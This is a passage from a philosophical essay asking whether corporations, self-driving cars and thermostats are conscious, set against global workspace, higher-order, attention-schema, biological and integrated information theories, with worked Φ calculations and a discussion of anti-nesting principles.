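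Schwitzgebel doubts that global workspace theory is true even of people. You may have a constant faint experience of your feet in your shoes, although this information is hardly ever in the workspace. This is difficult to check, because asking yourself whether you feel your feet may produce the feeling, just as opening a refrigerator door turns on the light. Conversely, a speaker's wish to impress her colleagues may influence everything she does during a talk without being conscious from moment to moment. Even if experience and the workspace always occur together in vertebrates, we can't assume that they do in other systems. An octopus has much of its nervous system spread through its body, and its parts often act fairly independently. Evidence from vertebrates would be an even poorer guide to whether a car or a company is conscious.

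### How much depends on the wording

Theorists disagree about what counts as a global workspace. Butlin, Long and colleagues proposed four conditions in 2023, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote: specialized modules that can work in parallel, a workspace with limited capacity, broadcast to all the modules, and attention that depends on the current state of the workspace. Other researchers require a set of modules that changes over time, or a workspace that has learned to translate between the internal codes of different modules.

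Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider several of these requirements too strict. Imagine that your working memory grew from about seven items to ten thousand. You would be conscious of far more, so they conclude that a workspace doesn't need a small capacity. Or imagine that surgeons added a module to your brain that could send information to the workspace but receive nothing back. This wouldn't make you unconscious, so the workspace doesn't have to broadcast to every module. They end up with these conditions, which they regard as necessary and jointly sufficient if the theory is correct:

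- The system contains modules that process information in parallel.
- The modules' representations compete to pass through a bottleneck into a workspace, and both the modules and the current state of the workspace influence which of them get in.
- The workspace maintains and manipulates these representations, partly to make them more coherent.
- The workspace broadcasts the results to sufficiently many of the modules.

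Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these conditions to language agents, programs that use a large language model to choose actions based on stored beliefs, plans and goals. Their main example is a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent keeps a file of everything it has observed, believed and planned, and retrieves entries by importance, recency and relevance. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents are not plausibly conscious by the theory's standards, because everything goes into the same file without competing to get in, and it isn't clear that the agents have separate modules.

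Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then redesign the agent. They divide the file into three modules, one for perceptions, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans, and connect all three to a central workspace. A ranking function periodically selects the ten most salient perceptions and the 40 highest-ranking beliefs, desires and plans, and only these 50 items can enter the workspace. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, an agent with this design is conscious if global workspace theory is true. The language model stays as it was, and they describe the changes as technically trivial.

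It is hard to believe that this rearrangement makes the difference between feeling nothing and feeling something, and many readers will blame the theory or the loose conditions. The thought experiments that support the loose conditions have the same weakness as Chalmers's traumatized creature. They begin with a conscious person and change one thing at a time. A person could probably lose any one of these features and stay conscious, but that doesn't show what a system without the others would need.

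The same conditions fit a corporation surprisingly well, although Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't discuss corporations. A company's departments work in parallel and compete for space on the board's agenda. An urgent problem can take up that space, and the board can also request a report on something it is already discussing. The board keeps track of its decisions and tries to make them consistent, as the board in the factory example had to, and then sends them to most of the departments. Many companies would fail the stricter condition set by Butlin, Long and colleagues, which requires broadcast to every module, because some part of a company, such as a remote warehouse, usually hears nothing from the board. If we require a workspace that has learned to translate between internal codes, it is doubtful whether the condition applies to a company at all.

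Whether a self-driving car has a workspace also depends on its software. Software that passes information in one direction, from the sensors to the brakes, has no workspace on any of these definitions. A car that can point its sensors back at a junction because of what it is currently planning comes much closer to having one.

Researchers developed theories of consciousness by studying humans and other mammals, and we don't know which features of these animals are essential to consciousness. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, call this the Specificity Problem, a name they take from Henry Shevlin. Anyone who decides that a company has a global workspace has therefore already decided how closely a workspace must resemble a human one to count.

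### Thoughts about thoughts

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. For example, to see an apple consciously, you have to represent that you are seeing an apple. List notes that some versions require you to form this second representation, while others only require that you be disposed to form it.

A thermostat represents the temperature but not its own reading of the temperature, so it doesn't meet the requirement of higher-order theories. In 1979 McCarthy observed that the machines built so far rarely had beliefs about beliefs, although programs would need them to work out what they didn't know. A self-driving car may have something similar, because its software often estimates how likely it is that a shape ahead is a pedestrian, which one could describe as representing how reliable its own perception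 is. If that is enough, ordinary driving software could be conscious, but if the system needs a concept of perception, the software almost certainly doesn't qualify. None of the writers discussed here draws either conclusion.

List says that nothing prevents a group from engaging in higher-order cognition. A board that notices a conflict between its commitments has taken a position on its own positions, which is close to Pettit's coawareness. An internal audit produces many more such positions.

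The main objection, which List takes from Peter Carruthers, concerns animals. Experts disagree about whether even chimpanzees can think about their own experiences, so most other mammals probably can't, let alone birds and fish. A theory that makes a well-audited company a better candidate for experience than a dog fails List's requirement that a bridge principle get the clear cases right.

Critics also suspect an infinite regress, because the thought about the apple might need a further thought to make it conscious. Chalmers answers that the higher-order thought can itself be unconscious, which stops the regress. Chandaria and colleagues then report the objection that it isn't clear how an unconscious thought could make anything else conscious. This is particularly puzzling for a company. If there is nothing it is like for the company to have a pricing policy, it is hard to see how an auditors'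 report about the policy would change that.

### A model of one's own attention

Michael Graziano's attention schema theory starts from how we control our bodies. The brain keeps a simplified model of where our limbs are, because it couldn't move them well without one. Graziano argues that it also keeps a simplified model of its attention, to help control it. This model leaves out how neurons work and depicts attention as something like a fluid essence that reaches out and takes hold of things. When we say we are aware of something, we are reporting what this model contains.

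Chandaria and colleagues think that an AI system with such a model might count as conscious on this theory. They don't apply it to cars, thermostats or companies, so what follows is inference. A thermostat has no attention to model, because it measures only one thing. A car may give more computing power to a busy junction than to an empty field, but it would also need to model this process and use the model to control it. List says that a company can turn its attention to a scandal. Its management committee may also keep a list of the issues the company is working on and use it to decide what to drop. Such a list is a simplified model of the company's attention in a fairly literal sense, but it shows the issues as items with deadlines and contains nothing like the essence that Graziano describes.

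Many philosophers object that Graziano's theory explains why we say we are conscious but doesn't explain experience itself. His supporters reply that experience, understood as something further to explain, is an illusion created by the brain's model of its own attention. If they are right, the claim that companies lack experience means only that companies have no inaccurate model of their own attention, and it is unsurprising that something can be an agent without one.

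### Living brains and bodies

Other principles tie experience to the brain. A principle that requires a living brain like a mammal's excludes companies and doesn't explain why brains are special. List adds that it doesn't distinguish a healthy, awake adult from someone in a coma. In 1990, Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested more specifically that consciousness accompanies neurons firing in synchrony, especially at around 40 times a second. But during a generalized epileptic seizure the brain is intensely active and highly synchronized, and the patient loses consciousness. List also objects that such a principle either doesn't apply to robots and groups or excludes them without much explanation.

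Other theorists look to the whole living body. John Searle compared consciousness with digestion, which a computer can simulate without digesting anything. Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris emphasize the way an organism regulates itself in order to stay alive. Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, list six features that matter on views of this type:

- an existence that can easily come to an end;
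- regulation of the body's internal condition;
- inference about that condition from internal signals;
- feelings or states that are good or bad for the organism;
- action through a body;
- the ability to sense its own physical state.

They allow, with what they call considerable charity, that a thermostat has some sort of homeostatic regulation. But it regulates the room's temperature, and nothing happens to the thermostat if the room stays cold. A self-driving car monitors its battery and acts through a body of sorts, but it does very little to keep itself in existence, because its owner charges and repairs it.

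A corporation is harder to classify. It has no living body of its own, so a literal reading of that requirement excludes it. But it can go bankrupt, and it constantly works to avoid this by watching its cash, cutting costs and replacing people who leave. If what matters is maintaining oneself against possible destruction, a corporation is a much better candidate than a car. A supporter of these views might answer that survival matters to a company only because it matters to its employees, owners and creditors. That seems plausible for a company whose owners would happily break it up and sell its assets, but less obvious for one that fights off a takeover its shareholders would have welcomed.

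The main objection to requiring life for consciousness resembles Schwitzgebel's argument from aliens. If we met beings who talked about their dreams, few of us would be sure they felt nothing just because they weren't biologically alive. Seth's supporters can reply that every being we know to be conscious is alive. But all of those beings also evolved on Earth, and that doesn't show that consciousness requires evolving on Earth.

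### The verdicts compared

The table lists what each view implies. Verdicts marked "stated" come from List, Schwitzgebel or Chandaria and colleagues. Those marked "inferred" apply a view to a system that these writers don't assess using that view.

| What goes with experience | Thermostat | Self-driving car | Corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency or cognition | Yes, if it is an agent (stated) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (stated) |
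| Sufficiently complex agency or cognition | Probably not (inferred) | Depends on the threshold (inferred) | Possible (stated) |
| Any information processing | Yes (stated) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (stated) |
| A global workspace | No (inferred) | Yes, if it has a central hub (stated) | Possible (stated) |
| Higher-order representation | No (inferred) | Depends on how demanding the condition is (inferred) | Possible (stated) |
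| A model of one's own attention | No (inferred) | Only if it has such a model (inferred) | Only if it has such a model (inferred) |
| A living brain | No (inferred) | No (stated for robots) | No (stated) |
| A living body | No (stated) | No (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) |

Since nobody knows which of these views is right, some researchers use several at once. Butlin, Long and colleagues developed an indicator method for AI systems in publications of 2023 and 2025. They turn the conditions that scientific theories associate with consciousness into a list of features and check which ones a system has. The four workspace conditions that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote are an example of such conditions. Each feature makes the system a somewhat better candidate for consciousness, but no single feature is decisive. The method assumes that performing the right computations is enough for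 consciousness, whatever the hardware. Searle would reject this assumption, and Seth has challenged it.

Chandaria and colleagues extend the method so that it doesn't depend on this assumption. They sort 37 indicators into five levels, which concern a system's behaviour, its computations, its physical causal structure, its organization as a living thing, and its relation to its environment. For each level, a statistical model estimates the probability that the system has what theories at that level consider sufficient for consciousness. The overall result is a weighted average,

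P(conscious) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄ + w₅p₅,

where each p is the estimate for one level and each w is our confidence that this is the level that matters. The weights add up to 1.

In the model, the thermostat meets two of the 37 indicators, homeostatic regulation and responses proportional to events. It scores 0.000 whichever level gets the most weight. A healthy human scores 1.000, and a fly scores 0.913 with equal weights. A large language model scores 0.397 on an optimistic reading of the evidence and 0.005 on a sceptical one. On the optimistic reading, its score rises to 0.793 if most of the weight is on behaviour and computation, and falls to 0.099 if most is on life and environment. The inputs were invented to show how the model works, so these scores don't measure how likely a fly or a language model is to be conscious.

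Chandaria and colleagues don't assess a car or a company. A company would probably resemble the language model, with fairly good results for behaviour and computation and poor ones for life. Its overall result, unlike the thermostat's, would then depend heavily on the weights. A company would also be difficult to assess fairly. Chandaria and colleagues say that the absence of an indicator shouldn't count against a system to which it can't apply. They also discount human-like statements from systems trained to imitate people, for much the same reason that BP's apology is poor evidence of remorse.

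### Whether corporations are the safer example

The blog post *Agency without consciousness* has good reason to prefer corporations to cars and thermostats as examples of agency. But an example of agency without experience must also lack experience, and the case that corporations lack it is weaker than the post suggests. Higher-order theories imply that thermostats are not conscious, and may well imply the same of self-driving cars. Global workspace theory rules out consciousness in thermostats and in some designs of car. Both allow that a company could be conscious.

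The central planning that the post emphasizes requires combining information from many departments, which is roughly what a global workspace does. Self-review and self-modelling are forms of higher-order representation. So on global workspace and higher-order theories, the evidence that a corporation is an impressive agent is also evidence that it might be conscious.

Theories of consciousness can also favour machines over companies. Under integrated information theory, a machine with the right physical circuits might be conscious while a company is not, and List relies on the theory for that reason. Andy Clark's suggestion that consciousness requires millisecond precision is about the cortex. If the same requirement applied to systems without a cortex, a car's processors could meet it but a company's committees could not.

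We can avoid much of this uncertainty by considering a simple machine, such as a self-driving car whose software passes information from its sensors through prediction and planning to the steering, with no central hub, no estimates of its own reliability and no model of its attention. The car still represents the road, has a destination and acts to get there, so it is an agent in the functional sense. Every view in the table implies that it feels nothing, except those on which agency, cognition or information processing is enough for consciousness, and perhaps the one that sets a threshold of complexity. The case for calling the car an agent is weaker than the case for Intel, and Leffler and Baddorf would reject both. But anyone who accepts the functional definition can use this car to defend the view that agency is possible without experience, even if some corporations turn out to be conscious.

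## Whether corporations integrate enough information to be conscious

List's case against group consciousness rests on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. On this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect each other in ways we can't break down into the workings of separate groups of parts. Tononi calls the measure of this Φ (phi).

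A system can hold a great deal of information without integrating any of it. Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, give the example of a digital camera with a million light sensors. The camera can be in an enormous number of states, but each sensor responds only to its own piece of the scene, so the camera doesn't integrate the information. Your experience of a red triangle is integrated, because you don't see a colourless triangle and a separate patch of red.

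Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, derive the theory from what they take to be self-evident features of experience, such as that every experience is unified and specific. They then ask what a physical system must be like to have these features. List needs only a way to measure integration, not this derivation, and he takes a simplified measure from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a critic of the theory.

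### How to calculate Φ

Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, treats a system as a set of units with a rule that determines each unit's next state from the present states of them all. The calculation uses entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome we can predict with certainty has an entropy of 0. To find Φ:

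1. Divide the units into two parts, A and B.
2. Set the units in B at random, and work out how uncertain A's next state, Y_A, is for someone who knows A's present state, X_A. This quantity, EI(B→A) = H(Y_A | X_A), shows how much A depends on B.
3. Calculate EI(A→B) in the same way and add the two.
4. Divide the sum by the number of units in the smaller part. Otherwise it would often look cheapest to cut off a single unit, simply because one unit can't carry much information.
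5. Do this for every possible division and find the one with the lowest result. Φ is the sum from step 3 for that division.

In a system of two units that are each either on or off, each unit copies the other at every step. The system can be divided in only one way. If we set unit 2 at random, unit 1's next state is equally likely to be on or off, which contributes 1 bit. The other direction also contributes 1 bit, so Φ is 2 bits.

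Two such pairs, units 1 and 2 and units 3 and 4, can represent two departments of a company. If the departments are not linked, we can divide the company between them and find that neither depends on the other. Φ for the whole company is therefore 0, although each department has a Φ of 2 bits on its own.

Suppose we add a link, so that unit 1 copies unit 2 when unit 3 is on and switches off otherwise. If unit 2 is off, unit 1 will be off next whatever unit 3 does. If unit 2 is on, unit 1's next state depends entirely on unit 3. These cases are equally likely, so on average the first department's next state is uncertain by 0.5 bits. The second department still doesn't depend on the first, so the sum is 0.5. With two units in each part, this comes to 0.25 per unit, whereas every division that cuts through a pair comes to at least 1.5. Φ for the company is therefore 0.5 bits, still much less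 than the second department has alone.

The example averages over A's possible states, as List does. Aaronson uses the system's actual state, which would make Φ 1 bit when unit 2 is on and 0 when it is off. Tononi and his colleagues have revised the definition of Φ several times. List thinks the simplified version is good enough for his argument.

Calculating Φ exactly for anything as complicated as a company is far too difficult, because the number of possible divisions grows so quickly. Four units can be split in two in seven ways, but 300 units can be split in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe. Aaronson adds that we don't know the brain's detailed wiring, or even which of its physical features to count as states. Claims about the Φ of brains and companies are therefore informed guesses.

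### Why a company's Φ is probably low

List expects a typical corporation to have a Φ above zero but far below that of a rat or a mouse. He gives three reasons, and Max Kramer answers each in *What it might be like to be a group agent*.

One reason is that large organizations consist of fairly self-contained units. The people in a payroll office depend on each other much more than on the people in a research laboratory. Dividing the company between such units therefore loses little integrated information, as in the example of the two departments. At most, some smaller unit within the company might have a high Φ.

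Kramer concedes that what a company's personnel staff are doing hardly matters to its public relations staff. But he points out that other groups are much more interdependent. The soldiers in a platoon, for example, constantly tell each other where the enemy is and what supplies are left. He also argues that a company does combine information from all its departments when it acts as a company. Similarly, some brain circuits can detect lines in isolation, but we see whole objects only because the brain combines their results with those of other circuits.

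The comparison with the brain shows that a system can have specialized parts and still be highly integrated. But Kramer counts only the information that matters for the group's task, while Φ is not limited to that information. A merger may require information from every department, but if the departments mostly work separately, dividing the company between them would still lose little integrated information. The platoon supports Kramer's main claim that groups could in principle be conscious, but it is a much weaker objection to List, who is talking about typical corporations, courts and states.

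Engel and Malone are more optimistic about companies. In their example, a delay in designing a new car also holds up manufacturing and sales, so we can't explain what each department does by looking at it alone. They also measured an approximate version of Φ in real groups. They recorded who was communicating at each moment in four-person teams, and found that teams with a higher Φ tended to do better across a range of tasks, with a correlation of 0.37. Groups of Wikipedia editors with a higher Φ also tended to produce better articles.

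These results suggest that integration is a real and useful property of groups, but they don't suggest that groups have much of it. A team of four people, each either communicating or silent, has only 16 possible states, so its Φ could never exceed 4 bits on this measure. Engel and Malone leave open whether Φ is related to consciousness.

A low Φ for a whole company doesn't rule out a highly integrated core. A single employee who neither affects nor responds to anyone would reduce the company's Φ to 0, however integrated his colleagues were, because cutting him off from them would lose no information. List therefore also considers the board of directors, which he compares to the brain's cortex. He argues that if we replaced some of the directors with a random process, the others would respond sensibly and the board's procedures would keep it working fairly well. He infers that the remaining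 directors don't depend much on the ones replaced.

Kramer's counterexample is a tennis doubles pair. If a random process replaced one player, the other would have to cover the whole court and would behave very differently. Kramer also doubts that a board would cope as well as List supposes. He is right about tennis, but two players who share an aim are acting jointly and don't obviously form a group agent.

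A calculation supports List's view of boards if the directors influence each other only by voting. Suppose each director is for or against a proposal, and after the vote they all adopt the majority's position. However many directors' positions we randomize, the others learn only whether the proposal passed, which is at most 1 bit of information. Φ adds the information passing in both directions between two parts of the board, so it can't exceed 2 bits, however many directors there are. For three directors it is about 1.3 bits, less than for two units that copy each other.

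Real directors also talk to each other, which makes List's inference weaker. If half the board started shouting random words, the company might survive, but it would be very hard to predict what would happen in the other directors' brains. Φ measures this physical unpredictability, not how well the board does its job. So a board can have robust procedures even if its members strongly affect each other.

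List's remaining reason is that individuals do most of a company's information processing, and the connections between them add only a moderate amount. Chalmers has a similar worry about the United States. In reply, Kramer points to long-term couples, who rely on each other to remember different things, and to brainstorming sessions, in which the best ideas often combine what several people have said.

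Kramer's examples show that people who communicate can achieve something that none of them would achieve alone, but not that they exchange much information compared with what is exchanged inside each person's brain. Two people in conversation exchange a few words a second, while billions of neurons in each of their heads affect one another. If we treat neurons as the units, the division of a company that loses the least information will almost certainly fall between people, and it will lose very little.

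Suppose we instead treat each employee as a single on-off unit and ignore what happens inside their heads. On the simplified definition, a system of such units can't have more bits of Φ than it has units, so a company with 100,000 employees would have at most 100,000 bits. The limit for a mouse's brain, which has tens of millions of neurons, is hundreds of times higher. The company's limit isn't realistic, because employees have more than two states, but a richer description of them would have to raise it hundreds of times over to match the mouse's.

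List's conclusion about ordinary corporations therefore seems right if Φ is the correct measure, mainly because people exchange far less information than each brain processes. He accepts that some science-fiction group could have a much higher Φ. The exclusion postulate in Tononi's theory would separately rule out experience in a company that is less integrated than its members are.

### Why Schwitzgebel reads the theory differently

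Schwitzgebel thinks the same theory favours group consciousness. In Tononi's early work, nearly any system whose parts affect each other, even a simple light sensor, has some integrated information and therefore some experience. The parts of the United States clearly affect each other. Schwitzgebel thinks the country is probably at least as well integrated as a small mammal, because Americans communicate so much and respond so sensitively to one another.

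List agrees that the country's Φ is above zero, but he thinks Schwitzgebel uses "integration" in a looser sense than the theory does. Schwitzgebel's figure of 100 trillion connections is an estimate of how much information people exchange in total, whereas Φ depends on how much they exchange between parts of the country when it is divided where exchange is lowest. A country could have a vast number of connections within its cities and relatively few between them.

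Φ does count every physical effect, including light that reaches people's eyes but that they ignore, which helps Schwitzgebel's argument. A crowd in Times Square may therefore be more integrated than we would guess from its conversations. But hardly anyone in Hawaii can see anyone on the mainland, so we can still divide the country into two parts that exchange little information per person in the smaller part. The same applies to a company with offices in different cities.

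List describes his own view of group consciousness as "glass largely empty". If he is right, corporations could have a minute amount of experience, so they would not strictly be examples of agency without experience. But they would still show that a system can be a very capable agent with almost no experience, which is nearly as surprising. A large company can plan a factory years ahead, which a mouse can't do, but on this theory the mouse would have far more experience.

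### Computers and self-driving cars

The theory also counts against consciousness in a self-driving car, though the simplified formula doesn't always show this. Suppose unit 2 copies unit 1, but unit 1 ignores unit 2. EI is then 1 bit in one direction and 0 in the other, so the simplified Φ is 1 bit. But List reports that Tononi and Koch attribute a low or even zero Φ to purely feed-forward systems, in which each layer affects only the next, outside events determine the input, and the output has no effect on the rest of the system. Driving software that passes information straight from the sensors to the steering is roughly feed-forward.

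More sophisticated software wouldn't help either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory requires physical integration, not just functional integration. This depends on how the computer's circuits affect each other, not on how an engineer would describe the program. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a conventional computer would probably not count as one thing on this theory. It would break down into many small parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it was running.

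A driving program with a central hub might therefore satisfy global workspace theory, but under integrated information theory the hub would bring the car's computer no closer to having experience. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes the latter theory as a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism, because it implies that even a perfect simulation of a human brain on an ordinary computer would not be conscious. But according to the theory, a silicon brain would be conscious if its physical parts affected each other in much the same way as those of a natural brain.

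Integrated information theory implies that the programs of the automated firm that sells washing-machine parts feel nothing, or almost nothing, as long as they run on conventional computers. On this theory, the firm could check its commitments, revise its forecasts and outcompete its rivals, and none of this would count as evidence of experience. A functionalist about experience would see that as a reason to doubt the theory.

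### Evidence from the brain

Some of the evidence for the theory comes from comparing the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, with the cerebral cortex. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex has about 16 billion, yet people who lose the cerebellum remain conscious with little change, while people who lose the cortex lose consciousness. The number of neurons alone therefore can't explain the difference. Tononi's explanation is that the cerebellum's modules have few connections with each other, so it integrates much less information than the cortex.

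Studies of sleep and anaesthesia also provide evidence. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse through the skull and record the brain's electrical response from the scalp. In a conscious person, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. When consciousness fades, the response either stays local or spreads in a uniform, stereotyped way. List quotes Tononi and Koch's report that an index of the response's complexity falls in every condition in which people lose consciousness. The index was high in every conscious person tested by then, whether healthy or a neurological patient.

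The index is medically promising, particularly for patients who can't speak or move. But it isn't Φ, and other theories could explain the same results. A brain that broadcasts information widely should also respond to a pulse in a widespread and complex way, so a supporter of global workspace theory might expect much the same pattern. The evidence makes it plausible that a human brain needs high integration to be conscious. It gives much weaker support to the claim that everything else, including a company, needs it too.

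### Aaronson's counterexample

Aaronson argues that a high Φ can't be enough for consciousness, because some very simple systems have it. His example is a system that performs a routine calculation on a list of numbers. For the list a, b and c, it calculates a + b + c, a + 2b + 4c and a + 3b + 9c, and it follows the same pattern for longer lists. It then divides each result by a suitable prime number and keeps the remainder. Every result depends on every number in the list, and however we divide the system, the parts depend on each other as much as possible.

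Mathematicians call the table of multipliers a Vandermonde matrix. In fact it makes every division equally good, so the normalized score doesn't determine which one to use, and Φ is undefined. Aaronson solves this by keeping only the first half of the rows and using each of them twice. For a list of n numbers, this gives

Φ = (n/2) log₂ p,

which is half of all the information in the system. With about 100 trillion numbers, he says, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. *What is IIT?* (2018) restates his conclusion as the prediction that such a contraption would be "billions of times more conscious" than a person. Calculations of this type help CD and DVD players to correct errors, and hardly anyone thinks that a DVD player has a rich inner life.

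Aaronson argues that networks of simple logic gates can integrate a great deal of information even when each gate has only a few connections. He says this in reply to the possible objection that real circuits can't connect everything to everything else.

Aaronson recounts in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi accepted the consequence, replying that even a flat square grid of simple logic gates would be conscious if it were large enough. Aaronson estimates that a grid of n gates has a Φ of about the square root of n, while the same gates in a single line have a tiny Φ however many there are. Tononi argued that science often overturns common sense, as Copernicus did, and that we should judge a theory by how well it explains facts such as the difference between the cortex and the cerebellum.

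Aaronson answers that we have no independent measure of consciousness to check our clearest judgements against. If a new thermometer indicated that boiling water was colder than ice, we would conclude that it didn't measure temperature. He also points out that Tononi relies on such a judgement himself when he treats it as an established fact that the cerebellum lacks experience. Nobody has shown that it doesn't have an experience of its own, separate from ours. If Tononi's assumption is acceptable, his critics may also take it as established that a grid of logic gates lacks experience.

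This seems right, and it is a serious problem for the theory as a complete account of consciousness. But List doesn't need a complete account. The DVD player shows only that a high Φ isn't sufficient for consciousness, and Aaronson allows that it might still be one necessary condition among several. If it is, a system with a low Φ can't have much experience, which is all List needs to conclude that corporations have little or none.

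However, Aaronson's calculation also gives us a reason to distrust the formula when it gives low values. He repeated rows, which made the system less integrated in the ordinary sense but gave it a definite and very high Φ. Pruss (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right*, suggests that the simplified Φ may not measure integration correctly. If so, consciousness might still depend on integration despite Aaronson's counterexample, but List couldn't use the formula to show that companies are poorly integrated. He would have to rely on the more general observation that people exchange little information compared with what their brains process.

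### The 2025 test

In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) compared integrated information theory directly with a version of global workspace theory. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed in advance which results would count against them. Researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) had already published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*.

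In the experiment, 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, and reported when they saw particular targets. Most of the images were not targets, so the researchers could study what happens when people see something without having to report it. They used brain scans for 120 people and magnetic recordings for 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons.

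The theories make different predictions about where and when the brain represents what a person sees:

| | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Mainly at the back of the cortex | The prefrontal cortex must be involved |
| How the brain maintains it | Activity lasts as long as the experience | Brief bursts when an image appears and disappears |
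| Which areas interact | Areas at the back of the cortex, throughout the experience | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly |

A computer program could distinguish faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using data from electrodes at the back of the cortex, and with about 70% accuracy using data from prefrontal electrodes. Guessing would give 50%. These results were consistent with both theories. But the direction a face was turned was clear only from activity at the back of the cortex, although people plainly saw it. Adding the prefrontal data didn't improve the program's accuracy, which was also consistent with both theories.

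The timing results were better for integrated information theory. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the image. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern of one burst when the image appeared and another when it disappeared. But activity representing the direction of a face faded after about half a second, while the face was still visible.

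Integrated information theory did worst on its prediction about how brain areas interact. It predicted sustained, rapid synchronization between early visual areas and areas that respond to particular categories, such as faces. The agreed analysis found only brief synchronization at lower frequencies, most of which was a response to the image's appearance. That analysis didn't support global workspace theory's prediction either, though a further analysis outside the agreed test found brief links with the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues note that few of their electrodes were in the early visual areas, so they may have missed some of the activity that integrated information theory predicts.

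Earlier tests of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory did not produce a winner. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, neither theory's central prediction fully held up. A later paper, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), sets out a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

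The test has limited significance for corporations because nobody calculated Φ. The predictions concerned where in the human brain integration should be highest and what activity it should produce, and Tononi could revise them while keeping his view that consciousness is integrated information. But the failed prediction about synchronization is closer to the idea behind Φ than the successful ones, since it concerns how parts of the brain affect each other. Many other theories also predict visual content at the back of the cortex, so the successful predictions give little additional reason to think that integration itself is what a company would need to be conscious.

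## Whether a conscious whole can have conscious parts

Tononi's theory would also rule out experience even in a highly integrated company, because the employees are conscious and, on his view, a conscious being can't have conscious parts. Rules of this type are called anti-nesting principles. *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (Schwitzgebel, 2015) explains their appeal. Most of us think that groups of people have no experience of their own. We can defend this by looking for a feature that individuals have and groups lack, or by granting that groups have all the right features and saying that consciousness doesn't nest.

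An anti-nesting principle alone doesn't determine whether the whole or the parts are conscious. But each of us knows that we have experiences, so if we have to attribute consciousness to either a company or its employees, we will choose the employees.

### Putnam's bees

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued that pain is a functional state. On that view, a swarm of bees with the right organization would feel pain as a swarm, in addition to any pain the bees felt. Putnam thought this was absurd. To exclude "swarms of bees as single pain-feelers", he added the condition that an organism capable of pain can't be divided into parts that are each capable of pain. BP's employees can feel pain, so if we treat them as BP's parts, the condition implies that BP can't feel pain.

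Schwitzgebel objects that Putnam gives no argument for the condition. Putnam doesn't explain why it would be absurd for actual swarms to feel pain, let alone why no swarm could ever evolve to do so.

Block showed that Putnam's condition has strange consequences. Suppose tiny conscious organisms get into your brain and each decides to do the work of one neuron. You go on talking and working as before, and if you burn your hand, you pull it away and complain. Under Putnam's condition, you no longer feel the burn, because your brain now consists of things that can feel pain themselves. We can't check whether that is true, but Putnam's only reason for the condition was that it fits our intuitions, and most people would find the idea that you had stopped feeling pain at least as absurd as the cases the condition was meant to rule out.

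### The exclusion postulate

Under Tononi and Koch's exclusion postulate, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ has experience. In one of their examples, five small systems have a Φ of 0.19 each, and weak links between them form a larger system with a Φ of 0.03. So the five small systems each have a little experience, and the larger one has none. Tononi adopted the postulate only after his early work on the theory, and Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Why Tononi Should Rethink His Rejection*, admits that he had previously taken the theory as an easy case for group consciousness.

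On this view, two people in conversation have two experiences, and there is no third that belongs to the pair. The pair has a Φ above zero because each person affects the other, but each person's brain has a much higher Φ. By the same reasoning, even a company that integrated more information than a mouse's brain would feel nothing as long as its employees' brains integrated more than the company did.

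If the postulate is true, corporations don't have even the minute amount of experience that List's view allows, so they are strict examples of agency without experience.

Tononi and Koch base the postulate on their claim that every experience is definite. When you see a blue book, your experience includes its colour but not your blood pressure, and the experience flows at a certain speed. They infer that the physical system responsible for an experience must have equally definite borders. They also appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more things than we need. If a neuron's effects already contribute to your experience, counting them towards a second, overlapping experience would count them twice.

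In *What it might be like to be a group agent*, Kramer accepts that experiences are definite but denies that the postulate follows. Several people can each have a definite experience of the same scene, and a group's experience could be just as definite as theirs. He compares this with awareness, since a group may keep track of something that no member knows. If each member knows only their own age, the group may still keep track of the most common age. So a group can have its own perspective, even one that depends entirely on its members.

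The example of the spectators doesn't quite apply, because their brains don't overlap, and Tononi and Koch only deny that overlapping systems can both be conscious. But Kramer is right about the inference. We can infer what belongs to your experience from its definite contents, but not whether the neurons that produce it also help to produce some other experience.

Occam's razor is a better reason for some rule of this kind. Your brain without one particular neuron is almost as integrated as your whole brain, and so is your brain without a different neuron. If every integrated system had experience, there would be billions of nearly identical minds in your head. But a rule against near-duplicates would avoid this without ruling out conscious companies, since a company is nothing like a duplicate of one of its employees. Schwitzgebel adds that when one thing is part of another, it is often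 unclear which is unnecessary. Nobody denies that hydrogen atoms exist on the grounds that we have already counted the proton and the electron. He also thinks Tononi can't rely on the apparent absurdity of group experience, since Tononi attributes a little experience to a simple light sensor.

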